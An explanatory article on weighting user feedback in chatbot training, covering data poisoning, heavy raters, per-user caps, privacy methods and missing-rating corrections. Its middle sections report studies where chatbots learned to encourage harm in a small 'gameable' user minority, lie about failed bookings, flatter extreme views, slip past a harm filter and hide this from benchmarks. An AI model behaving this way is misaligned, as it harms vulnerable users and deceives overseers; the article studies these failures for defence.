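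*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback that had to poison at least 5% of the data, and it leaves open why the method was so resistant. The reward model may be the reason. Hillel's and Souly's teams trained the language model directly on the planted examples, whereas Meta AI's hearts were used to train a reward model first. A falsehood then has to survive two rounds of training, and the reward model can score it only if the chatbot produces it during the second.

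How a company selects its data also matters. If it trains on every rating it receives, a person's 100 ratings are all used, however many other people take part. If it draws a fixed number of examples from a growing pool, as Meta could have done for its million-example heart data, the expected number from that person depends on their share of the pool and shrinks as others add ratings.

### A sincere heavy rater

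The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* directs every rating at one claim, whereas someone who rates 500 answers in ordinary use will rate few about the same fact. Ordinary users also mostly rate answers the chatbot was already likely to give, and another thumbs-up has almost no effect when an answer's probability, p, is close to 1.

Sincere raters also reach such numbers slowly. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, an average user would need to receive about 100,000 messages to give 100 hearts, while an attacker can click on every response. But hostile users may not bother to rate, and those in BlenderBot 3's trial rated less often than other people.

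A person who likes a cheerful tone might reward it 500 times, whatever the subject. But everyone else's ratings also provide evidence about tone, so they can offset these 500 in a way that they can't offset the attacker's. If the company holds 100,000 ratings, the cheerful rater supplies 0.5% of the evidence on tone.

The same person could have much more influence on an obscure subject. Suppose 80 of the 100,000 ratings concern bookbinding and the heavy rater gave 60 of those 80, or 75%. WildChat's most prolific storytellers show that real users can have interests this narrow, although nobody knows whether such users rate the responses they get.

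So the MIT result applies best to a heavy rater who has a firm preference about something few others rate. It is weak evidence about whether one person could make a chatbot more flattering or verbose for everyone.

### When 2% of users reward bad advice

A minority of users can also change a chatbot's behavior without rating more often than other users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to harm themselves or others.

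The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. In the most relevant setting, it acted as a therapist. A user described a problem such as gambling, smoking or a violent temper, and the chatbot replied once. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot answered a batch of 160 opening messages.
2. Another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
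3. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, and discarded the other 140.
4. They trained the chatbot on these 20 conversations with KTO and began again with the new version.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds, as a therapist and in three other settings. In those three, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, played down the risks of things they were considering, and agreed with their political views, however extreme. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, an online summary of the study, calls the assumption that all users reward such replies "highly unrealistic".

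Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged what they were tempted to do, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade at even smaller percentages.

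The majority could not outvote the minority because the two groups were rating different conversations. Let q be the chance that a given user is gameable, judging by whatever the chatbot can see. Suppose that a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. On average, the harmful reply earns a higher rating if

q × g > (1 − q) × l

If the chatbot can't tell users apart, q is 2% for everyone, and harmful replies produce an average net gain only if g is more than 49 times l. But if 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others share some trait, a user with that trait has a 65% chance of being gameable. Harmful replies to users with the trait then produce an average net gain even when g and l are equal.

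### How the chatbot told users apart

The chatbot received notes about each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes on gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. That looks like a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues ran further tests, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users.

In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled when it had one reply to work with but did well with two.

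When all users opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. The chatbot can therefore also harm people outside the minority if it mistakes them for gameable users.

The way the researchers chose training examples probably helped the minority. In a batch of 160 conversations, 2% is about three. If those three were among the ten best rated, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the positive examples. Real feedback buttons may have a similar effect, because people are more likely to click when they feel strongly. A small group that loves an answer can give a large share of the thumbs-up even if it is a tiny part of the audience.

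These results did not depend on participation inequality. The researchers used each opening message only once, so no simulated user built up a large number of ratings. A cap on ratings per user would have changed nothing. Heavy raters could make the problem worse if the people who are most easily led also give the most ratings, but no published evidence shows whether they do.

### Why averages hid the harm

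Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training on feedback. The benchmark questions did not include the notes that triggered the harmful behaviour, so the chatbot answered them as it would answer the majority of users.

Average satisfaction would have been just as misleading. If encouragement raises the gameable users' ratings from 4 to 9 and nobody else's experience changes, the overall average rises by 0.1 points. An A/B test large enough to detect that would show the manipulative version as a small improvement.

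Reading the conversations can work better. A language model judge could detect blatant harm, as in the therapy setting, but often missed subtler steering. The judge also needs conversations like those in the training data, which usually only the company has.

The chatbot's own explanations were a poor guide to why it gave harmful advice. The team asked a version trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. When they gave the same fictional person the traits of gameable users and then those of other users, both the reasoning and the advice changed. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

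### Safeguards that failed or backfired

As a precaution, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from public safety data sets into every round of training to keep teaching the chatbot safe behaviour. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the chatbot's benchmark scores improved, so the precaution made it look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

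In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

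These failures show that a filter can only remove harm it can detect. Better filters might still work, since the judge was a small model from 2024.

### Simulated raters and later tests

Every rating in the experiment came from a language model simulating a user. The experiment therefore assumes that some people are gameable, and the researchers chose the 2% figure. They argue that some real users probably do reward harmful encouragement, and that testing this on vulnerable people would be unethical. *Who's in Charge?* offers some support for the first claim, since it reports that users approved of potentially harmful conversations with Claude.

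In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simulated users, half of whom were gameable. They then measured how much more harmful each model was with gameable users than with the rest.

Selective harm appeared again, but it depended on the model and the setting. When the chatbot acted as a therapist, larger models showed less of it (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). When it acted as a general assistant, larger models showed more, with correlations of +0.81 for giving advice and +0.72 for discussing politics.

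To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Larger models were more cautious when they were instructed to act as therapists and told explicitly that the user was vulnerable. When the only clue was the user's tone, such as an eagerness for approval, larger models were better at noticing and exploiting it. Commercial assistants usually have to rely on clues like tone.

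Safety training gave some protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no selective harm.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. With GRPO, a chatbot can learn only from behaviour it already produces fairly often for that prompt. The 2% experiment trained on the best-rated few of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if one user rated it very highly. Meta AI's heart training also compared responses to a single prompt, which may have given it some of the same protection against rare harmful replies.

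The follow-up gives another reason to be cautious about simulated raters. In the therapy and advice settings, ratings tended to rise when the chatbot asked the user questions, whereas the real users in Nie and colleagues' data tended not to give a thumbs-up to clarifying questions.

Half of the follow-up's users were gameable, so it did not test whether 2% would be enough under GRPO. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment, with either simulated or real users.

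## Limits per user and other corrections

A per-user cap limits how many ratings from one person enter the training data. If person k gave nₖ ratings and the cap is T, the developer keeps at most T of them, and the person's weight in a pooled average becomes

min(nₖ, T) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, T)

Equal weighting keeps every rating but divides each of person k's terms in the loss by nₖ, the number of ratings that person gave, so that everyone's terms have the same total weight. Neither equal weighting nor a limit per user measures whether a person is honest, which BlenderBot 3's trust scores were meant to do.

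### What a cap changes

In the invented example of 1,000 raters, ten people gave 500 ratings each and approved of flattering answers 80% of the time. The other 990 gave far fewer and approved 40% of the time. The last two columns of the table show how many independent ratings would give an equally precise average, depending on ρ, the correlation between two ratings from the same person.

| Method | Ratings kept | Approval of flattering answers | Effective number of raters | Equivalent ratings, ρ = 0 | Equivalent ratings, ρ = 0.1 |
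|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7,700 | 66% | 23 | 7,700 | 230 |
| Cap of 100 | 3,700 | 51% | 100 | 3,700 | 800 |
| Cap of 20 | 2,900 | 43% | 206 | 2,900 | 1,260 |
| Cap of 1 | 1,000 | 40.4% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal weight | 7,700 | 40.4% | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,090 |

Everyone in the example approves of plain answers half the time, so a cap of 100 still leaves flattery narrowly ahead. Any cap below 90 reverses the ranking. A real developer would have to try several caps to find the threshold.

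Capping each person at 20 ratings discards 62% of the ratings. If each person's ratings are uncorrelated with one another (ρ = 0), precision falls accordingly. But if they are even mildly correlated, the capped data give a more precise estimate than the full data, because ten people no longer account for 65% of the weight.

Weighting users equally gives 90% of the weight to the 900 people who rated once, so one careless rating from any of them counts as much as 500 careful ratings from someone else. If ρ is 0, the weighted average of all 7,700 ratings is only as precise as a simple average of about 1,110.

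A cap can also remove most of the ratings on an obscure subject. In the bookbinding example, one person's 500 ratings included 60 of the 80 on that subject. Keeping a random 20 of the 500 would leave two or three about bookbinding. That person would no longer dominate the subject, but the model would have only about 22 bookbinding ratings to learn from. The developer could instead keep all 500 and weight each one by 20/500, which gives the person the same total weight as the cap would.

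A cap on ratings per user raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. Submitting 100 hostile ratings, as in one of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, would take five accounts under a cap of 20.

### Limits borrowed from privacy research

Privacy researchers have studied contribution limits for a different reason. Differential privacy is a guarantee that a result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A developer achieves it by adding random noise, and smaller values of a parameter called ε give more privacy. The noise has to hide the largest contribution anyone could make, so one prolific person can force the developer to add far more noise for everybody.

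Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, worked out the best cap for estimating a total, such as the number of ratings in a data set. The expected error is at most

T/ε + Σₖ max(0, nₖ − T)

The first term is the noise and the second is the data lost to the cap. Raising the cap T by one adds 1/ε of noise and recovers one rating from each person still above the cap. The error is therefore smallest when about 1/ε people are above the cap, no matter how far above it they are. For the invented raters, the best cap is 20 when ε is 0.05. When ε is 1, the best cap is 500, which limits nobody.

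Amin and colleagues tried this on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people and found that no fixed percentile worked well at every level of privacy, including the median, a common rule of thumb. Among the invented raters, the median is one rating, so using it as the limit would discard 87% of the data.

Because the goal is to reproduce the original total, the formula counts everything the cap removes as error. Amin and colleagues warn that a cap leaves the most active users under-represented and that these users often behave differently from occasional ones. A developer worried about heavy raters believes instead that the original data over-represent them. That developer can't use the privacy calculation to choose a cap, because the calculation already assumes how much each person should count.

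Privacy experiments show how much caps reduce model performance in practice. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 records in the training data, and the busiest had 5,049. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better.

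| Records allowed per sender | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity with strong privacy (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 35.2 |

Without noise, going from two records to five helped much more than going from five to ten. A modest cap may therefore do little harm, although predicting emails is a different task from predicting approval. Keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than keeping a random selection. Amin and colleagues kept each person's first examples, which would be a poor choice for chatbot ratings because the oldest ratings are the most likely to be out of date.

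Chua and colleagues also tested a method that limits influence during training instead of discarding data beforehand. At each step it selects a batch of users and some of each user's records, then calculates the gradient, the change to the model's parameters that each record calls for. It averages these into one gradient gₖ per user and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C:

gₖ / max(1, ‖gₖ‖ / C)

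Each step then changes the model by the average over users, plus noise. A developer who only wanted to limit the influence of heavy raters could leave out the noise. Each selected user would then contribute one bounded update per step, whether they had given 5 ratings or 500.

Other ways of protecting privacy cope badly with heavy raters. One is to flip some thumbs at random, so that nobody can be sure what a person really clicked. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that protecting someone who gives m ratings means leaving each one unflipped with a probability of only

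e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

With an ε of 1, that is 73% for a single rating but 50.05% for each of 500, which is barely better than chance. Under their assumptions, the error of this method grows as users contribute more. Their own method averages each user's gradient, and its error bound shrinks as users contribute more.

### Modelling each rater

A cap changes how much a person counts but not how the model reads their clicks. Rater-specific terms do the reverse. The simplest version gives each person a generosity term bₖ:

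P(thumbs-up) = σ(r + bₖ)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a user approves of nearly everything, training can raise their bₖ instead of the scores of responses on the topics they talk about.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adds two such terms to an existing reward model. The test used PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The predicted score is

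αₖr + βₖ

where βₖ is person k's baseline and αₖ is how strongly their scores respond to the model's reward. Someone with few ratings gives only a rough estimate of either, so Raj blends the person's own estimate with the population's:

ω × (own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population estimate), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² measures how much people really differ, and V is the uncertainty of this person's estimate, which shrinks as they give more ratings. If V equals τ² after 10 ratings, a person with 10 ratings gets half their own estimate and half the population's, while someone with 500 gets 98% their own.

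For 1,394 people with at least six ratings each, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points when everyone shared one baseline and slope. Estimating these separately for each person lowered the error to 23.7, and blending the separate and shared estimates lowered it to 23.3, 8.6% below the shared version. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because raising or stretching all of a person's scores doesn't change their order.

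The population estimate for αₖ is an average that gives more weight to people whose own estimates are more certain, who tend to be those with many ratings. Blending therefore pulls the estimates for occasional raters towards those of prolific raters. A developer who wanted equal influence would have to change the weights in that average.

Generosity terms also don't account for real differences in taste. The ten invented heavy raters approve of flattering answers 30 percentage points more often than plain ones, and a personal baseline can't explain that gap. The model would need another term, cₖ, that applies only to flattering answers. On the scale used inside σ, cₖ would be about +1.39 for the ten and −0.41 for everyone else. Its average over people is −0.39, which favors plain answers.

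Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single chatbot for people with different tastes should aim at this kind of average across users. They prove that no method can learn the resulting ranking from anonymous comparisons. But even a little information about raters helps. A developer who knows that two comparisons came from the same person can estimate how much tastes differ and partly correct for that.

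Shirali and colleagues tested the case with the richest data, using Anthropic's public data and three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average preference 89.6% of the time, while one trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The second method required a label from every type of user on every pair, which a company can't get from private chats.

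### Who counts as one person

Limits per user work only if the company can tell which ratings came from the same person. Families share accounts, and one person can open several. If each of the ten heavy raters in the invented example spread their ratings over ten accounts, a cap of 20 would let through 200 ratings from each of them, and approval of flattery would be 57% instead of 43%. Equal weighting would be less affected, with approval at 44%.

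But equal weighting fails badly if people can rate without a lasting identity. If the ten used a new browser session for every rating, they would look to the company like 5,000 extra people, most of whom liked flattery. Counting each apparent person once would put approval at 73%, higher than with no correction.

Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, describe the same difficulty in protecting privacy. To limit each user's contributions correctly, a company must keep stable identifiers that it could otherwise delete. Identifiers such as browser cookies also don't match people one to one, and the people who care most about privacy change their identifiers most often. With chatbot ratings, these people would avoid the cap without meaning to.

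A company that removes user IDs from feedback, as Anthropic does, can still apply a cap. It could count each account's ratings for the month and drop any beyond the limit before removing the ID. To weight users equally, it could replace the ID on each rating with a weight, rounded so that an unusual total such as 487 didn't identify anyone. Rater-specific terms need a lasting anonymous code for each user, because fitting the model requires linking ratings from the same person.

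### People who never rate

Caps, equal weighting and rater-specific terms only shift influence among people who rate, so they can make an estimate worse if raters differ from other users. Suppose the 1,000 raters came from 100,000 users, and the other 99,000 would have approved of flattering answers 60% of the time. Approval among all users would then be 59.8%. The raw figure of 66% would be off by about 6 points, and the equally weighted figure of 40.4% would be off by about 19.

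Morandi and Viswanathan's correction for missing ratings, published in May 2026, groups conversations into topics by meaning and estimates the share q of satisfactory answers in each. It then averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings. If people rate programming answers five times as often as recipes, programming still counts only in proportion to its share of conversations.

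Weighting by topic doesn't help if dissatisfied users click more readily within a topic. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 40% of the answers were satisfactory and users rated 10% of both the good and the bad ones. They would also result if 80% were satisfactory and users rated 5% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. The two counts can't determine all three unknowns, which are the share of satisfactory answers (q) and the response rates for good and bad answers.

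To choose between such explanations, the method needs outside knowledge of how people click. If users are c times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and p is the positive share of the ratings, then

q = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

Morandi and Viswanathan assume that c is probably around 2.5 and that values from about 1.4 to 4.6 are quite plausible. In the example, q is 62% when c is 2.5, 48% when c is 1.4, and 75% when c is 4.6.

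They tested this in their simulation of biased ratings, which used responses from the public UltraFeedback collection. The table shows how many percentage points each method's estimate was from the true share of satisfactory answers.

| Largest value of c in any topic | Plain average | Weighting by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
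| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an error of 25 to 43 points for the plain average and 4 to 13 for the full method, but its detailed results start at 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the full method did worse than no correction because it assumed a bias that wasn't there. Without the outside knowledge, similar statistical models were off by 22 to 33 points at the setting where c could reach 10.

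In 50 repeated simulations, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide, so they could rarely show whether a chatbot had improved. The test also favoured the method, because at the main setting the simulated values of c had a typical size of about 3.2, close to the assumed 2.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set c from its own counts by assuming that about half of all answers are satisfactory and dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up. In the example, this gives 60/40, or 1.5. Putting 1.5 into the formula gives a q of 50%. Any other pair of counts would give the same result, because the calculation returns the initial assumption. The full method treats c as uncertain and can move away from 50%, but the counts alone don't provide the missing information.

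The correction groups ratings by topic, not by person, so it treats 500 ratings from one enthusiast as 500 independent pieces of evidence. Where heavy raters dominate a topic, its result will be skewed towards their views and too confident. A developer could cap each person's ratings before applying the correction. The simulation also left out almost half the responses because they fitted no clear topic, and it treated every rating as honest.

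A related technique, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of being given. Each rating from someone who rates one answer in ten would count 10 times, and each rating from someone who rates one in a thousand would count 1,000 times. This corrects for differences in how often people rate, but a single mistaken rating by the second person would also count 1,000 times. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a study of recommender systems, notes that the method depends heavily on accurate response rates and adds a lot of variance.

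Developers can also estimate response rates with a second model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions such as copying an answer. People often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a friendly chat, even if they enjoyed it. The method therefore treats an uncopied answer as possibly liked. It trains one model to predict whether the user liked a response and another to predict whether they would act on it. The result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. The experiments used simulated user actions. The correction adjusts for differences between responses but not between people.

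### Asking people and reading their complaints

A company can avoid guessing at response rates by choosing whom to ask. If 400 randomly chosen users each judge a randomly chosen answer and all of them reply, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.05

A company would learn more about its typical user from a few hundred such replies than from thousands of volunteered clicks that are off by 20 points. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise recommend checking their estimate against a small set of answers whose quality people have judged.

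The advantage disappears if most people ignore the request. Suppose 30% reply and 60% of them are satisfied. The true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who stayed silent was dissatisfied, to 88%, if they were all satisfied. If 90% replied and the same share were satisfied, the range would be 54% to 64%. Repeated requests would annoy users, so this method is better suited to occasional checks than to collecting training data continuously.

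Users also complain in the chat itself, for example by correcting the chatbot or rephrasing a question. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used one language model to find such complaints in real conversations and another to classify whether each would apply to everybody who asked the same question. The second model classified 47.9% as applying to everybody. The rest reflected personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them.

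The researchers then asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are rough, because the automated judge and a human checker agreed only weakly on whether real problems had been fixed. Complaints also helped both models on test cases with planted errors, where agreement was strong.

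A company that relied on automated comparisons could easily overlook this benefit. In the real conversations where only the version informed by the complaint had solved the problem, a stronger model chose that version 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% of the time for the smaller model's.

Asking whether each complaint would apply to everyone filters out some individual tastes. But like the reply signals in BlenderBot's data, complaints give the most influence to the people who write most, so complaints would need a per-user cap too. They also leave out unhappy people who say nothing.

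### Should everyone count equally?

The case for equal weight is that a chatbot's default behaviour affects everyone who uses it, and rating more responses doesn't give a person a greater claim to decide what others get. Shirali and colleagues take the equal average as their default because unequal weights need a strong justification. Theoretical work often assumes equal weights too. In the model in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each comparison comes from an annotator picked uniformly at random, so all annotators contribute equally in expectation, whereas in a real product some users submit more ratings than others.

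One argument for giving frequent users more weight is that they have more experience. Someone who has used a chatbot for programming every day knows which answers fail an hour later, while a newcomer may approve of code that only looks right. Frequent users also have more at stake, because an improvement that helps someone who receives 1,000 answers a month will improve many more answers than one that helps someone who receives 10.

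The argument that heavy users have more at stake supports weighting people by how much they use a chatbot, not by how much they rate its answers. If two people each receive 1,000 answers, they have the same amount at stake even if one rates 500 and the other rates none. Pooling their ratings gives all the influence to the person who rated. Inverse-propensity weighting comes closer to what the argument requires because it tries to give every answer the same weight, whether or not it was rated.

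Heavy use is also an imperfect sign of benefit. Some people use a chatbot constantly because it serves them well, but others may do so because they are lonely or because it tells them what they want to hear. Weighting their feedback by use could reinforce the chatbot behaviour that keeps them coming back. Experience is a better reason for extra weight on factual questions, such as whether a program runs, than on matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound cheerful. A company could therefore give experienced users more say on programming answers and count everyone equally on tone.

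People who agree to weight users equally can still disagree about what to count. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. In head-to-head votes, medium beats both long and short two to one. But if strength of preference counts, long and short both have a higher average score than medium. Thumbs record whether users approve, but not how strongly, so weighting thumbs equally favours an answer that most people find acceptable over one that some people love.

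Shirali and colleagues call the choice of weights a social and policy question, and suggest that a policymaker might sometimes give disadvantaged people more weight. A company that pools its ratings is also choosing weights.
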